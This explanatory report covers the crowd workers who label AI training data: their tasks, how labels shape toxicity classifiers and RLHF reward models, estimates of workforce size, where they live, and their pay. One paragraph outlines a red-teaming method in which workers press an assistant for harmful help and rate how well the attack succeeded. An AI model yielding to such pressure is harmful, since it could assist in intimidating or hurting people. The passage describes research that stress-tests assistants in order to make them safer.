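# The crowd workers who label data for AI: where they live and whose values their labels carry

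## What do annotators do, and how does a label become part of an AI system?

Annotators are paid to label, rank, write or check data that developers use to train or test artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The literature also calls them labellers, raters or data workers. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) reports that ImageNet took the manual work of more than 50,000 people. Researchers used this collection of 14 million labelled images to show the power of deep learning in 2012. The requester is the company or researcher who commissions the labels, writes the instructions and accepts or rejects the work.

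Many annotators label data for companies based in richer countries than their own. This may matter little when a label records a plain fact. But other labels record an annotator's opinion about what is rude, harmful or helpful, and a system trained on those labels applies that opinion to millions of people.

### Four common tasks

In image tagging, an annotator might look at a photograph and say whether it contains a bicycle. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024), which applies lessons from survey research to data labelling, uses this as its example of a factual task. If the photograph is clear, two careful people should give the same answer.

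Annotators who label toxicity are giving an opinion. They read a comment from a Wikipedia discussion page, such as "You are a big fat idiot, stop spamming my userspace", and rate it on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". The example comes from *Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019), a study of automatic toxic comment detection.

In a preference comparison, an annotator judges which of two model answers is better. For example, someone asks a chatbot for a story about a wise frog, the chatbot writes two, and the annotator picks the better one. The frog appears in the instructions OpenAI gave its annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail. Those annotators also rated each answer from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for such things as violent content or harmful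 advice.

In red teaming, annotators try to provoke a harmful answer from an AI system. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked workers to do this in conversation with an AI assistant built by Anthropic. A worker might ask for help with frightening a neighbour and keep pressing when the assistant declines. After each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately let the workers decide what "harmful" meant.

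### Three ways to organise the work

Open crowd platforms work like marketplaces. A requester posts small tasks on a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, which dates from the mid-2000s and supplied the workers for ImageNet. People take the tasks as independent contractors and earn a fee for each, often without any contact with the requester or one another. Appen, Clickworker and Microworkers developed using this model. Arends (2026) reports in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* that Outlier, which belongs to the data company Scale AI, also pays contractors by the task.

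Outsourcing firms employ annotators, often in offices, and sell their work to AI developers. Arends interviewed a Kenyan woman who worked nights for Sama, a San Francisco firm with offices in Nairobi. She checked in with a biometric scan at 10 p.m. and worked until 6 a.m. in software that belonged to Meta, the client. In Madagascar, Tubaro and colleagues found small and medium-sized companies that fill large orders from France. Some of the jobs, such as map updates for military use, give workers access to sensitive data. People supervise the workers at such firms, while algorithms do most of the managing on platforms. The firms charge considerably more per item than platforms do, and *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) attributes their appeal to the better quality that clients expect.

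Managed pools combine features of the marketplace and the firm. The requester, or a vendor on its behalf, selects a limited group of workers, usually contractors rather than employees, then trains them and stays in touch with them throughout the project. For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI found about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork, gave them a screening test and answered their questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI had also hired and trained its own labellers, instead of using Mechanical Turk, for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020).

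Strictly, crowd work means small tasks that a platform offers online to many people who work separately, so only the open platforms qualify. Much of the published research uses the term more loosely. Eckman and colleagues group Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI together as crowdworker panels. Ganguli and colleagues call all 324 members of their red team crowdworkers, although 17 of them came from Upwork and earned an hourly rate.

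The types of business also overlap. Clickworker and Appen now also sell managed teams. Some workers in Madagascar win tasks on an international platform and pass them on to friends and relatives in their living rooms. One French worker who checked a voice assistant for an American company got the job through a Chinese platform, a Japanese website and a Spanish recruiter, and an Italian contractor managed the work day to day.

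*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) points out that researchers know more about microtask platforms than about outsourcing firms. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) reports that annotation has shifted from crowdsourcing to outside vendors, but *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) places most data workers on microtask platforms. A finding about Mechanical Turk may therefore hold for a large part of the workforce but be a poor guide to work in an outsourcing firm's office in Nairobi.

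### From a comment to a toxicity classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, in this case toxic and non-toxic comments. To train one, developers usually want a single correct answer for each comment, but annotators often disagree. Developers commonly solve this by having several people judge the same comment and using the most common answer, called the majority label.

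Even this simple rule leaves room for choice. About ten annotators rated each comment in the Wikipedia toxicity data. *Towards non-toxic landscapes* counted a comment as toxic if at least three ratings were on the toxic side of the scale and they outnumbered those on the healthy side. If three people find a comment toxic, two find it healthy and five choose "neither", the comment is toxic under this rule, but it would be non-toxic under a rule that required more than half of all ten raters to find it toxic.

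*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes the full procedure for a related dataset, in which annotators marked personal attacks in about 116,000 Wikipedia comments. (The toxicity dataset of 159,686 comments was made the same way, according to *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (2017).) The researchers tried several wordings of the question and kept the one on which annotators agreed most. Workers on the platform CrowdFlower then took a ten-question test, and the researchers removed those who scored below 70%, roughly the worst 2%. At least ten of the remaining workers judged each comment. Their agreement was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Other studies of abusive comments had found similar values.

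Next comes training. The classifier takes in the text of a comment, broken into short strings of characters or words, and puts out a probability p that the comment is an attack. Training changes the classifier's internal numbers so as to make this error small:

−[ y log(p) + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

Here y is the label. If seven of ten annotators saw an attack, the majority label sets y to 1, and training pushes p towards 1 as though all ten had agreed. Wulczyn and colleagues also tried using the share of annotators as the label, so that y was 0.7. The error is then smallest when p is 0.7, so the prediction still reflects the three who disagreed. Classifiers trained on shares did better, even at predicting the majority label. The finished program scored 63 million comments about as well as three crowd workers who pooled their judgements.

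Jigsaw, the Google unit where two of the three researchers worked, turned this line of work into Perspective API, a free online service that gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service. Researchers used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data in 29 of the papers, and to evaluate what language models write in 61. OpenAI used it to evaluate InstructGPT. The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but models trained on text it filtered will outlast it.

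Opinions about right and wrong conduct enter the process at several points. The requester decides what "toxic" means and which answers to the test questions are correct. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, but its annotators could apply the label if either condition held. The annotators decide whether a particular comment fits. Whoever combines the ratings decides how many annotators must call a comment toxic for the label to apply, and whoever uses the classifier picks the score above which a comment is removed.

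Training can also produce judgements that nobody intended. In Jigsaw's early tests, the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues could not trace such biases to their source, partly because Jigsaw never documented who the annotators were.

### From a comparison to a chatbot

Chatbots learn annotators' preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which a second model stands in for the annotators. To train InstructGPT, for example, OpenAI first had contractors write sample answers to about 13,000 prompts and trained a language model to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers, from best to worst, for each of another 33,000 prompts. Each pair of answers in a ranking serves as one preference comparison, so a ranking of four gives six comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36.

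The comparisons then train a reward model, which reads a prompt with an answer and returns a single number, the score. The scores relate to people's choices through this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r_A and r_B are their scores, and P is the probability that an annotator will prefer A to B. The expression exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores one point more than B, the probability is about 0.73, and if A scores three points more, it is about 0.95. Only the difference between the scores affects P, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

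At the start of training, the reward model's scores are no better than guesses. For each comparison, the developers compute a loss, −log(P), where P is the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. When the model gives one answer a probability of 0.73, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose that answer and 1.31 if the annotator chose the other, and the larger loss leads to a larger correction. After many thousands of comparisons, the model can score answers that no annotator has seen.

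In the RLHF stage itself the chatbot answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts here without any human labels. The quantity to maximise was, leaving aside an optional term that protects other skills:

r − β log(p_new / p_start)

Here, r is the answer's score, p_new is the probability the chatbot in training assigns to that answer, and p_start is the probability it assigned before this stage began. The number β, which OpenAI set at 0.02, determines how heavily a departure from the starting point counts against the answer. Without this penalty, the chatbot could drift into odd text that happens to score well.

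Red-team data can be used in the same way. Ganguli and colleagues trained a reward model to give the lower score to the reply the worker had called more harmful. They used this model for RLHF and for a simpler method in which the assistant drafts 16 replies and shows only the two with the highest scores.

Choosing the "better" answer is a value judgement from the start, and the requester shapes it as much as the annotator does. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same person could follow the instructions and rank the same two answers in opposite orders. The workers in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) received much less guidance and largely followed their own intuitions about what was helpful and harmless. Some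 developers instead get comparisons from a model that follows written principles, a method known as AI feedback.

These comparisons preserve even less disagreement than the toxicity data. To save money, OpenAI had a single contractor judge most comparisons, although its contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Suppose instead that 100 people compared answers A and B, and 73 preferred A. The best-fitting reward model would score A about one point higher than B. That gap reflects the size of the minority but not who belonged to it, even if all 27 came from one country. A chatbot trained to earn higher scores will then tend to give everyone answers like A. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists two presumptions behind the method: that choices between pairs can serve as a basis for human values, and that one model can represent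 the preferences of many people.

### Residence, nationality and ethnicity

The Global South means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. Authors differ on which countries it includes, and some prefer other names, such as "Majority World" in *Data Work in Egypt* or "Global Majority" in Arends's article.

Locating annotators requires knowing whether a source reports their residence, nationality or ethnicity. Residence is the country where a person lives, nationality is citizenship, and ethnicity is the group a person identifies with. A Filipino citizen living in California is a resident of the United States, a national of the Philippines and perhaps Southeast Asian by ethnicity. Residence largely determines which wages and labour law apply. Nationality is a better guide than residence, though still a rough one, to where someone grew up and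 formed their values, while ethnicity establishes neither that nor the wages and labour law that apply.

Sources often blur residence, nationality and ethnicity. Ouyang and colleagues say their contractors mostly live in the United States or Southeast Asia. They may have known this from hiring, but their published survey of 19 respondents covers only nationality and ethnicity, not residence. In that survey, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino and another 22% as Bangladeshi, while 53% gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. The list of ethnicities had no South Asian option, so some Bangladeshi respondents may have chosen Southeast Asian. Ganguli and colleagues recruited workers "based" in the United States and asked about ethnicity, using US census categories, but not nationality. A worker who had moved from Lagos to Houston a year earlier would appear in their figures as a Black or African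 American worker based in the United States.

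## How many people do this work, and where do they live?

No census of annotators exists. Labour-force surveys seldom count online workers separately and may list them as self-employed or day labourers. Platforms rarely publish details about their workers. Posch, Bleier and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce*, found no official statistics on crowd work, and *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* reports none for data workers on that continent.

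Published estimates range from a few million people to several hundred million, mostly because they count different things. Evidence on where annotators live is also patchy. On the few open platforms with usable figures, most workers appear to live in low- and middle-income countries, and many appear to live in South Asia. Mechanical Turk, the platform researchers have studied most, is an exception because so many of its workers are American.

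### What the World Bank's 435 million counts

The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023) estimated how many people do paid tasks or jobs online through a platform, a much larger group than data labelers because it also includes workers such as software developers and translators. Two publications present this estimate as the number of data workers alone. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, cite the World Bank for a figure of 150 to 430 million "data laborers", and RESET's *"Magic" AI Is Exploiting Data Labour in the Global South* gives 154 to 435 million people who curate and label data for AI. The Star's *Online gig work is growing rapidly, but workers lack job protections* (2023) correctly reported the 435 million as online gig workers. Natarajan, Barua and colleagues, in *Lessons from Online Gig Work in India and Indonesia*,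 apply the number to the whole gig workforce, although the World Bank had left out offline work such as driving and food delivery.

The figure of 435 million comes from a World Bank survey conducted in 17 low- and middle-income countries in mid-2022. The polling firm RIWI showed the questions to people who had mistyped a web address or landed on a disused site. They could answer in English or one of 12 other languages. The key question was whether, in the past 12 months, they had done any short job that they found through a website or app and carried out entirely online. Of the 7,015 people who finished the survey, 956 were online gig workers.

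The World Bank weighted the answers by age, sex and education, worked out the share of gig workers in each country and multiplied it by the number of internet users there. It then had to cover the countries it had not surveyed. For this it used web traffic, on the assumption that a country with 10% of its region's visits to gig platforms also has 10% of the region's gig workers. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa had 17.5 million gig workers between them and accounted for 80.6% of the visits from sub-Saharan Africa, so the total for the region was:

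17.5 million / 0.806 = 21.7 million

The regional totals came to 412.5 million. The survey covered no North American country, so the World Bank added 22 million for the United States. It took this number from an older count of 44 million workers registered on online platforms in the United States, the United Kingdom and other European countries, assuming that half were American.

The survey is a weak basis for a world total. It reached an average of 56 gig workers per country, and for East Asia and the Pacific outside China, the World Bank extrapolated from the Philippines alone. The total also includes people who did only one small task in a year. The World Bank classed only 132.5 million people as main gig workers, who spend many hours on online work and earn a substantial part of their income from it. In Vietnam and the Philippines, its numbers for main gig workers were within about 20%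 of those from labour-force data, but its numbers for all gig workers were more than four times as high.

The World Bank's lower estimate, 154 million, relies on the platforms' own numbers. Researchers found the number of registered workers for 327 platforms, about 60% of those they had identified, and used a statistical model to predict the rest from web traffic. People in the World Bank's surveys had joined an average of 1.83 platforms, so the Bank divided the total number of registrations by 1.83 to avoid counting people more than once. The result probably misses many workers in China, where traffic data are poor.

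Some people sign up out of curiosity and never complete a task, so the World Bank estimated the number of active workers from each site's monthly visitors, after subtracting accidental visits and clients. It gives the result as 52 million in one place and 60 million in another. Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany estimated in 2021 that only 14 million of 163 million registered workers had ever done a job.

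### From gig workers to annotators

The World Bank's follow-up note, *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?*, narrows the count to microwork, small digital tasks that often take seconds or minutes. In the 17-country survey, 16.5% of online gig workers did only microwork and 19.4% combined it with freelancing. The note gives a combined total of 156.4 million people, about 36% of the 435 million.

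The same percentage yields very different numbers when applied to the other totals:

| Starting total | Who is in it | 35.9% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 435 million | People who did any online gig work in the past year, from the survey | 156 million |
| 154 million | People registered on at least one platform | 55 million |
| 52 to 60 million | Registered people who are probably active | 19 to 22 million |
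| 14 million | Registered workers who had ever done a job, as estimated in 2021 | 5 million |

These sums are rough because survey respondents and registered platform users may differ in their mix of microwork and freelancing, but they show that the 156 million figure depends on the most generous starting point. An older World Bank study, which Posch and colleagues cite, put the number of microworkers at about 9 million in 2016, up from 4 million in 2013. The similarity between the figures of 156 million microworkers and 154 million registered gig workers is a coincidence.

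Even the smallest of these numbers includes people who never label data for AI. The note's list of microtasks includes image annotation and sentiment analysis, but also answering surveys, solving the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and liking posts on social media. On the large platform that the World Bank studied, data collection made up 45% of the tasks, followed by work to raise a website's search ranking or bring it visitors. A typical worker did 11 kinds of task, and the same person might tag photographs and write fake product reviews, so it is hard to say who counts as an annotator.

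Narrower counts are much smaller. According to Eco-Business' *AI boom is dream and nightmare for workers in Global South*, India had an estimated 50,000 annotators freelancing on platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Clickworker, and another 20,000 working full-time for outsourcing firms. NASSCOM, an Indian industry body, expected up to a million full-time and part-time annotators by 2030. India is one of the largest markets for this work, so if its total of 70,000 was even roughly right, the worldwide total at the time was far below 55 million.

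Companies' own worker counts are hard to add up. *Development of AI* (Rani, Gobel and Dhir, 2024) reports that Appen has access to more than a million workers in about 170 countries, but this counts everyone it can call on, and many of them may also work for its competitors. Sama says it has connected more than 15,000 people with work since 2008, and Karya, a platform for people in rural India, says it has reached 35,000 since 2017. Both totals include people who have since left.

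### Which countries do the workers live in?

S4YE (2023), a World Bank programme on youth employment, reports that low- and middle-income countries account for 40% of the traffic to 545 online gig platforms. Their share of the workers is probably higher, because the traffic includes clients, and most of the demand comes from high-income countries. Worker profiles also suggest that most gig work takes place outside rich countries.

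The World Bank's note on microwork has better evidence, though only from one large, unnamed platform. The researchers collected the public profiles of more than 4,200 workers. Half of those who joined in 2009 lived in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 84% of those who joined in 2023. The note's text describes these figures as shares of all users, but its chart sorts workers by the year they joined. South Asia drove much of the growth, and sub-Saharan Africa was underrepresented. The share from poorer countries rose steadily from 2013 until the COVID-19 pandemic, after which the share from high-income countries began to grow again.

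The platform's algorithm determined which profiles the researchers could see, so they tried sorting the list in several ways to reduce the algorithm's influence. People who joined in 2009 and later closed their accounts may also be missing. The 50% figure is therefore less reliable than the 84% figure, and neither is much evidence about other platforms.

The note gives the share of each country's online gig workers who do microwork, which ranges from 26% in Egypt to nearly 60% in Argentina and Lebanon. It does not list the countries with the most microworkers. Egypt could still have more than Lebanon, because its population is much larger. The survey covered only about 56 gig workers per country, so these percentages could easily be off by more than ten points.

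We also can't use the 435 million figure to work out how workers divide between rich and poor countries. The World Bank says its regional totals exclude high-income countries, and the only rich country it then added was the United States. This choice of countries is why about 95% of the gig workers in the total are outside North America.

Until recently, the best source of regular data on workers by country was the Online Labour Index, which researchers at the University of Oxford started and later ran with the United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO). *Where are online workers located?* (Lehdonvirta, 2017) reports that 24% of the workers observed for the index in early July 2017 lived in India, 16% in Bangladesh and 12% in the United States. Natarajan and colleagues find India, Bangladesh and Pakistan prominent in later data from the index.

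The worker data covered all kinds of freelancing, since they came from Fiverr, Freelancer, Guru and PeoplePerHour, where people sell services such as programming, design and translation. Software and technology was the leading occupation in the Indian subcontinent, so many of the Indians and Bangladeshis in the index were programmers. Natarajan and colleagues place data labelling under clerical and data entry work, which is only one of the index's categories. All four sites were in English, so the index undercounted workers in countries where few people speak English. It also missed much of the recent growth in work on chatbots because it stopped collecting data in summer 2024, as Stephany, Kässi and Lehdonvirta report in *The Online Labour Index*.

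### Differences between platforms

Researchers know most about workers on Mechanical Turk. Several studies, the latest by Difallah and colleagues in 2018, found that the large majority lived in the United States or India. Posch and colleagues suggest this is because workers elsewhere could be paid only in Amazon gift cards.

CrowdFlower, which supplied the annotators for the Wikipedia attack data and became Figure Eight in 2018, had a far more international workforce. Posch and colleagues surveyed its workers in ten countries in late 2016 and again in mid-2017 and obtained 11,946 usable responses. This is one of the largest surveys of crowd workers, but the researchers collected the same number of responses from every country, so it cannot show how CrowdFlower's workforce was distributed across countries. They included Venezuela, however, because it was the most active country on the platform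 at the time.

| Platform | Where its workers lived | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | More than 80% in the United States and India | A tracking website and several surveys up to 2018, summarised by Posch and colleagues |
| CrowdFlower (Figure Eight) | Venezuela was the most active country in 2016; in a separate sample of about 350 workers, 8.5% lived in India and 2.8% in the United States | Posch and colleagues, who also cite the smaller survey |
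| Microworkers | 60% in Indonesia, Bangladesh, India and the United States combined | A 2011 study cited by Posch and colleagues |
| Prolific | More countries than on Mechanical Turk, but no shares available | A 2017 study cited by Posch and colleagues |
| Toloka | No count of the whole workforce; one survey reached 100 workers in 16 Latin American and Caribbean countries | Williams and colleagues |

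The Toloka survey comes from *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Williams, De Los Santos and colleagues, 2025). The evidence on all the other platforms dates from 2018 or earlier, before developers began to hire large numbers of people to compare chatbot answers, so the proportions may have changed.

Where crowd workers live depends heavily on the platform. In 2016, a task posted on Mechanical Turk with no country restriction would have reached mostly Americans and Indians, while the same task on CrowdFlower would have attracted many more Venezuelans.

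Surveys of single countries add detail but do not count workers either. *Data Work in Egypt* surveyed 639 people, who completed an Arabic questionnaire posted on Microworkers and Clickworker between May and September 2024. More of them had worked on UHRS, a Microsoft platform, than on any other. Workers reach UHRS through companies such as Clickworker and Appen, so one person doing one job could appear in the records of two businesses.

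### Workers in outsourcing firms

Most of the numbers so far leave out people who work for outsourcing firms, because they do not find their jobs through a public platform. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, a study done with a union of African content moderators, tries to fill this gap. It identifies 17 firms that moderate content or label data, and reports operations in 43 of Africa's 55 countries. A firm may have an office in a country without employing annotators there, so these figures show how far the industry reaches but not how many people it employs.

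The company sizes on the map are not credible as counts of African annotators. The map lists 3,047,956 employees for Africashore, which would make it one of the largest employers in the world. It also lists 410,000 for Teleperformance Nigeria and 82,000 for Majorel Kenya. These two figures are probably the parent companies' worldwide workforces, and most of those employees do other work, such as answering customers' calls. Without payroll records or figures for each office, there is no sound basis for adding these numbers together.

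Better records might not solve the problem, because job titles and company descriptions can leave out data labelling. Union members told the researchers that some firms describe their business only as call-centre services. An employee may have a contract as a customer service representative but spend part of the day labelling data. Other firms, such as Sigma AI and Toloka, use remote workers in African countries without having an office there.

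### Counting people, hours or labels

Suppose 90 people in one country each label data for two hours a week, and ten people in another each do it for 40 hours. The first country has 90% of the workers but only 31% of the hours (180 of 580). If the full-time workers are also faster, the first country's share of the labels is even smaller.

A count of workers gives the same weight to someone who labels data occasionally and someone who depends on it for a living, but their hours vary widely. On the platform that the World Bank studied, 56% of workers did less than ten hours of microwork a week and earned less than a quarter of their income from it. Only about 10% were main gig workers. The Egyptian workers averaged 12.3 hours a week, while workers in an ILO survey of 75 countries, published in 2018, averaged 18.6.

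Quality checks change the proportions again. Posch and colleagues included four questions to catch people who were clicking at random or did not understand English well enough. In their first round, they collected 900 responses each from Indonesia and the United States, then discarded 55% of the Indonesian responses and 20% of the American ones. That left 401 Indonesians and 721 Americans, so the American share of the two groups rose from 50% to 64%. This was a survey, but annotation projects use similar checks, and a check in English can remove more people from some countries than from others.

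The best count depends on the question. The number of people matters for labour policy, while the number of hours shows where most of the work takes place. Finding out whose values a dataset carries requires knowing who produced the labels that the requester kept. Global estimates can't show this, especially because many requesters restrict tasks to certain countries. For example, all the workers in Anthropic's red-teaming study were based in the United States, regardless of where other workers on the same platforms lived.

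### Shared accounts and false locations

A platform's records can be wrong about who is working and where. In interviews for the World Bank and in earlier studies of African workers, people described sharing a single account. Newcomers sometimes cannot get work under their own names, so they use an established account with a good reputation.

The World Bank used five surveys with 6,113 responses to estimate how many workers share an account. It counted one worker for each person who always worked alone, two for each who sometimes hired others and three for each who regularly passed on tasks, which gave an average of 1.19 workers per account. The three is based on a survey in one region of Pakistan, and other assumptions about people who only sometimes hire others give averages from 1.13 to 1.24. The World Bank says it divided registrations by 1.83 to get its total of 154 million, and doesn't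 mention the 1.19 at that step. If it left the 1.19 out, including it would raise the total to about 183 million.

Sharing accounts mainly affects the count of workers, since the helpers often live near the account holder, like the friends and relatives in Madagascar. Buying or renting an account from someone abroad would also change where the work appears to be done. If a woman in Nairobi labels data through an account that a man in Texas opened, the platform credits her hours and labels to an American worker. Hiding the location of an internet connection could have the same effect.

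Workers have a reason to give a false location, because clients can limit tasks to certain countries. Williams and colleagues quote an online job advertisement that automatically rejected anyone from Bangladesh or Pakistan. One Egyptian worker claimed that tasks worth $20 in Egypt paid $450 abroad. Better-paid tasks are often reserved for people in rich countries, so false locations probably make the workforce look richer and more Western than it is.

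Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many accounts change hands or show a false country. The World Bank's factor of 1.19 does not correct for false locations. Its 17-country survey partly avoids the problem because it approached internet users directly instead of relying on their accounts. Payment records would not reliably show where workers live either. In the Egyptian survey, 120 people said they used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to transfer their earnings, so a count based on where the money goes could wrongly list them as living there.

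### Age, sex and education

Most annotators whose ages are known are young. The World Bank reports that more than half of all online gig workers are under 30, and about six in ten workers in its survey of the microwork platform were 30 or younger. In Egypt, 74% were between 18 and 34. Workers in the ILO's 2018 survey were somewhat older, averaging 33.

The balance between men and women varies by country. Men made up 55% of the workers in the World Bank's survey of the microwork platform, but 76% of those in the Egyptian survey. The ILO found that only one in five microworkers in developing countries was a woman. In early studies of Mechanical Turk, most American workers were women and most Indian workers were men, although the American group later became more balanced. On a freelancing platform that the World Bank examined in July 2023, South Asia had the most workers of any region and the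 lowest share of women. Williams and colleagues surveyed 100 Toloka workers in Latin America and the Caribbean and found that half were men and half were women, but a sample that small may not reflect the region.

Annotators also tend to be well educated, even though many tasks require little training. About two-thirds of the microworkers in the World Bank's survey had at least a bachelor's degree, as did 70% of those in Egypt. A degree made no difference to earnings on the platform. The World Bank suggests that graduates are more likely to have a suitable device and to hear about the work.

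Some of this pattern may come from the way researchers find workers. The World Bank's microwork survey was in English and appeared as a paid task on the platform, so it missed people who do not speak English or who ignored the task. Researchers know even less about employees of outsourcing firms. The survey that accompanied the African map had 81 respondents, most of them content moderators recruited through the union's network. Of the 66 who gave their location, 62 lived in Kenya. At the time, 83% of all respondents were out of work.

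Still, the surveys agree enough to show that annotators are not typical of their countries. Americans on Mechanical Turk were younger and better educated than the US population, and had lower incomes. An annotator in Egypt is likely to be a young man with a degree, and often comes from Cairo or Alexandria. An older woman in a village in Upper Egypt may well disagree with him about which comments are offensive.

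## Why is so much of the work done in poorer countries, and on what terms?

Developers save money by buying labels from countries where wages are low. Language, older outsourcing industries, economic crises and payment systems also help explain why so much of the work goes to Kenya, India or the Philippines and so little to other countries that are just as poor. Requesters can also restrict a task to certain countries, which sometimes keeps it in rich ones.

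### Wages, languages and call centres

American contractors who worked on ChatGPT earned about $15 an hour, while workers in Kenya earned less than $2 for similar tasks. These figures come from 2023 news reports cited in *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study by the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, for GIZ, the German development agency.

If a requester needs 100,000 labels that take a minute each, the work takes about 1,667 hours. Wages would come to $25,000 at the American rate of $15 an hour and about $3,300 at $2 an hour in Kenya. The requester saves less than the difference because an outsourcing firm adds its own costs and profit. Even so, the requester might get several Kenyan judgements of each item for the price of one American one.

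Wages are only one of the factors that determine where the work is done. Sub-Saharan Africa includes many of the world's poorest countries but has few workers on the microwork platform that the World Bank studied. In Madagascar, Tubaro and colleagues found that few people label data from home because internet connections are expensive. Annotators also have to understand the instructions, and somebody has to recruit and supervise them.

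India had many of these things in place before demand for AI data rose sharply. GIZ points to the country's long-established outsourcing industry, widespread English and large supply of graduates, many of whom can't find jobs that match their education. In the Philippines, Indonesia, Vietnam and Malaysia, companies expanded from call centres into annotation and content moderation. A firm that answers calls for an American bank already has an office, a good internet connection, and staff who speak English and are used to following a foreign client's rules.

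The Philippines also has close ties to the United States, its former colonial ruler. Tens of thousands of Filipinos moderate content for Western platforms. Others have found work through Remotasks, a platform run by Scale AI. Some platforms train people there for specialised tasks, such as marking objects in the laser scans that help self-driving cars detect their surroundings. These tasks pay somewhat more than simple tagging, but the workers still have no guaranteed income.

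French plays a similar role in Madagascar. The country already had an outsourcing industry, and its firms added data services for clients in France. Tubaro and colleagues describe a workforce that includes recent graduates, mostly men, who often speak good French and hope that experience with data will lead to a better job. They enter product data for online shops and transcribe newspaper articles. Their pay is similar to that in other local outsourcing jobs and fairly stable, because firms that negotiate large orders have a little bargaining power.

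Egypt has also added data work to an existing outsourcing industry. Several small firms serve companies in the Gulf, helped by a shared language, but others work for China. The owner of one Egyptian company said its staff in a Cairo suburb check footage from Chinese face-recognition cameras. That job requires little knowledge of the client's language.

Chinese developers also have a large annotation industry at home, much of it in inland provinces where wages are lower than in Beijing or Shanghai. Most of its labels go to Chinese companies, whereas Kenya and Madagascar export their work.

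Some firms deliberately recruit poor people, a practice known as impact sourcing. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) describes a firm in Buenos Aires with about 200 workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods and slums. When the firm began to expand to Brazil and other foreign markets in 2019, it had to teach its staff Portuguese and English. Language can limit which clients a firm serves even when its wages are low.

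### Economic crisis and payment in Venezuela

Hyperinflation in the late 2010s quickly eroded the value of wages in Venezuela. The country had many educated people with internet access but few well-paid local jobs. Online platforms paid in foreign currency and became the main source of income for some Venezuelans. In the World Bank's survey of microworkers, just over a quarter of respondents in Venezuela and Tunisia chose the work because it paid better than the traditional labour market.

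*The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) helps separate the effect of the crisis from that of the pandemic. It draws on 1,675 questionnaires from workers in Spanish-speaking countries, including 214 in Venezuela and 220 in Argentina, and on interviews with 62 people, 22 of them Venezuelan. COVID-19 restrictions pushed people towards platform work in 2021. A year later, poor economic conditions were still pushing people towards it in Argentina and Venezuela, but not in the other countries.

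Much of the work is organised differently in Argentina and Venezuela, though. For *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada interviewed ten workers at an outsourcing firm in Argentina and 33 Venezuelans who worked on three platforms. A platform can take on workers in Venezuela without opening an office or hiring a manager there.

Sending the work abroad requires a way to pay the people who do it. Six in ten workers in the World Bank survey used digital payment services, including PayPal, AirTM, Payoneer and Skrill. Most such services require a bank account, which many refugees don't have. Humans in the Loop, which gives annotation work to refugees, pays them through local charities instead. In most countries, Mechanical Turk offered workers gift cards, which are of little use for paying rent.

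### Country filters

A requester can choose which countries' workers see a task, which is called geofencing. On the platform the World Bank studied, the average price per task was at least three times higher in the United States than in Bangladesh. Geofencing may account for some of this gap, because it lets a requester post the same task at different prices in different countries. Workers in different countries may also choose different tasks or accept different minimum prices. A few tasks, such as photographing supermarket shelves, must be done in a particular country.

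Requesters can also restrict work to rich countries, as happened with Anthropic's red-teaming study. They might want Americans to judge American slang, or prefer not to send private data abroad.

Uber now collects AI data in both India and the United States. American drivers can earn extra money through its app by recording their voices or uploading images. In September 2025, the company began a trial of similar digital tasks with drivers in 12 Indian cities. Recordings of American accents and images of Mumbai streets are useful because of where they come from, so wages aren't the only consideration in where these tasks are done.

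### The companies in between

Developers often reach annotators through several layers of contractors. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva mapped these connections for SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, using company publications, press reports and trade union statements. She found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. Amazon had links to 18, and Google and Microsoft to 15 each.

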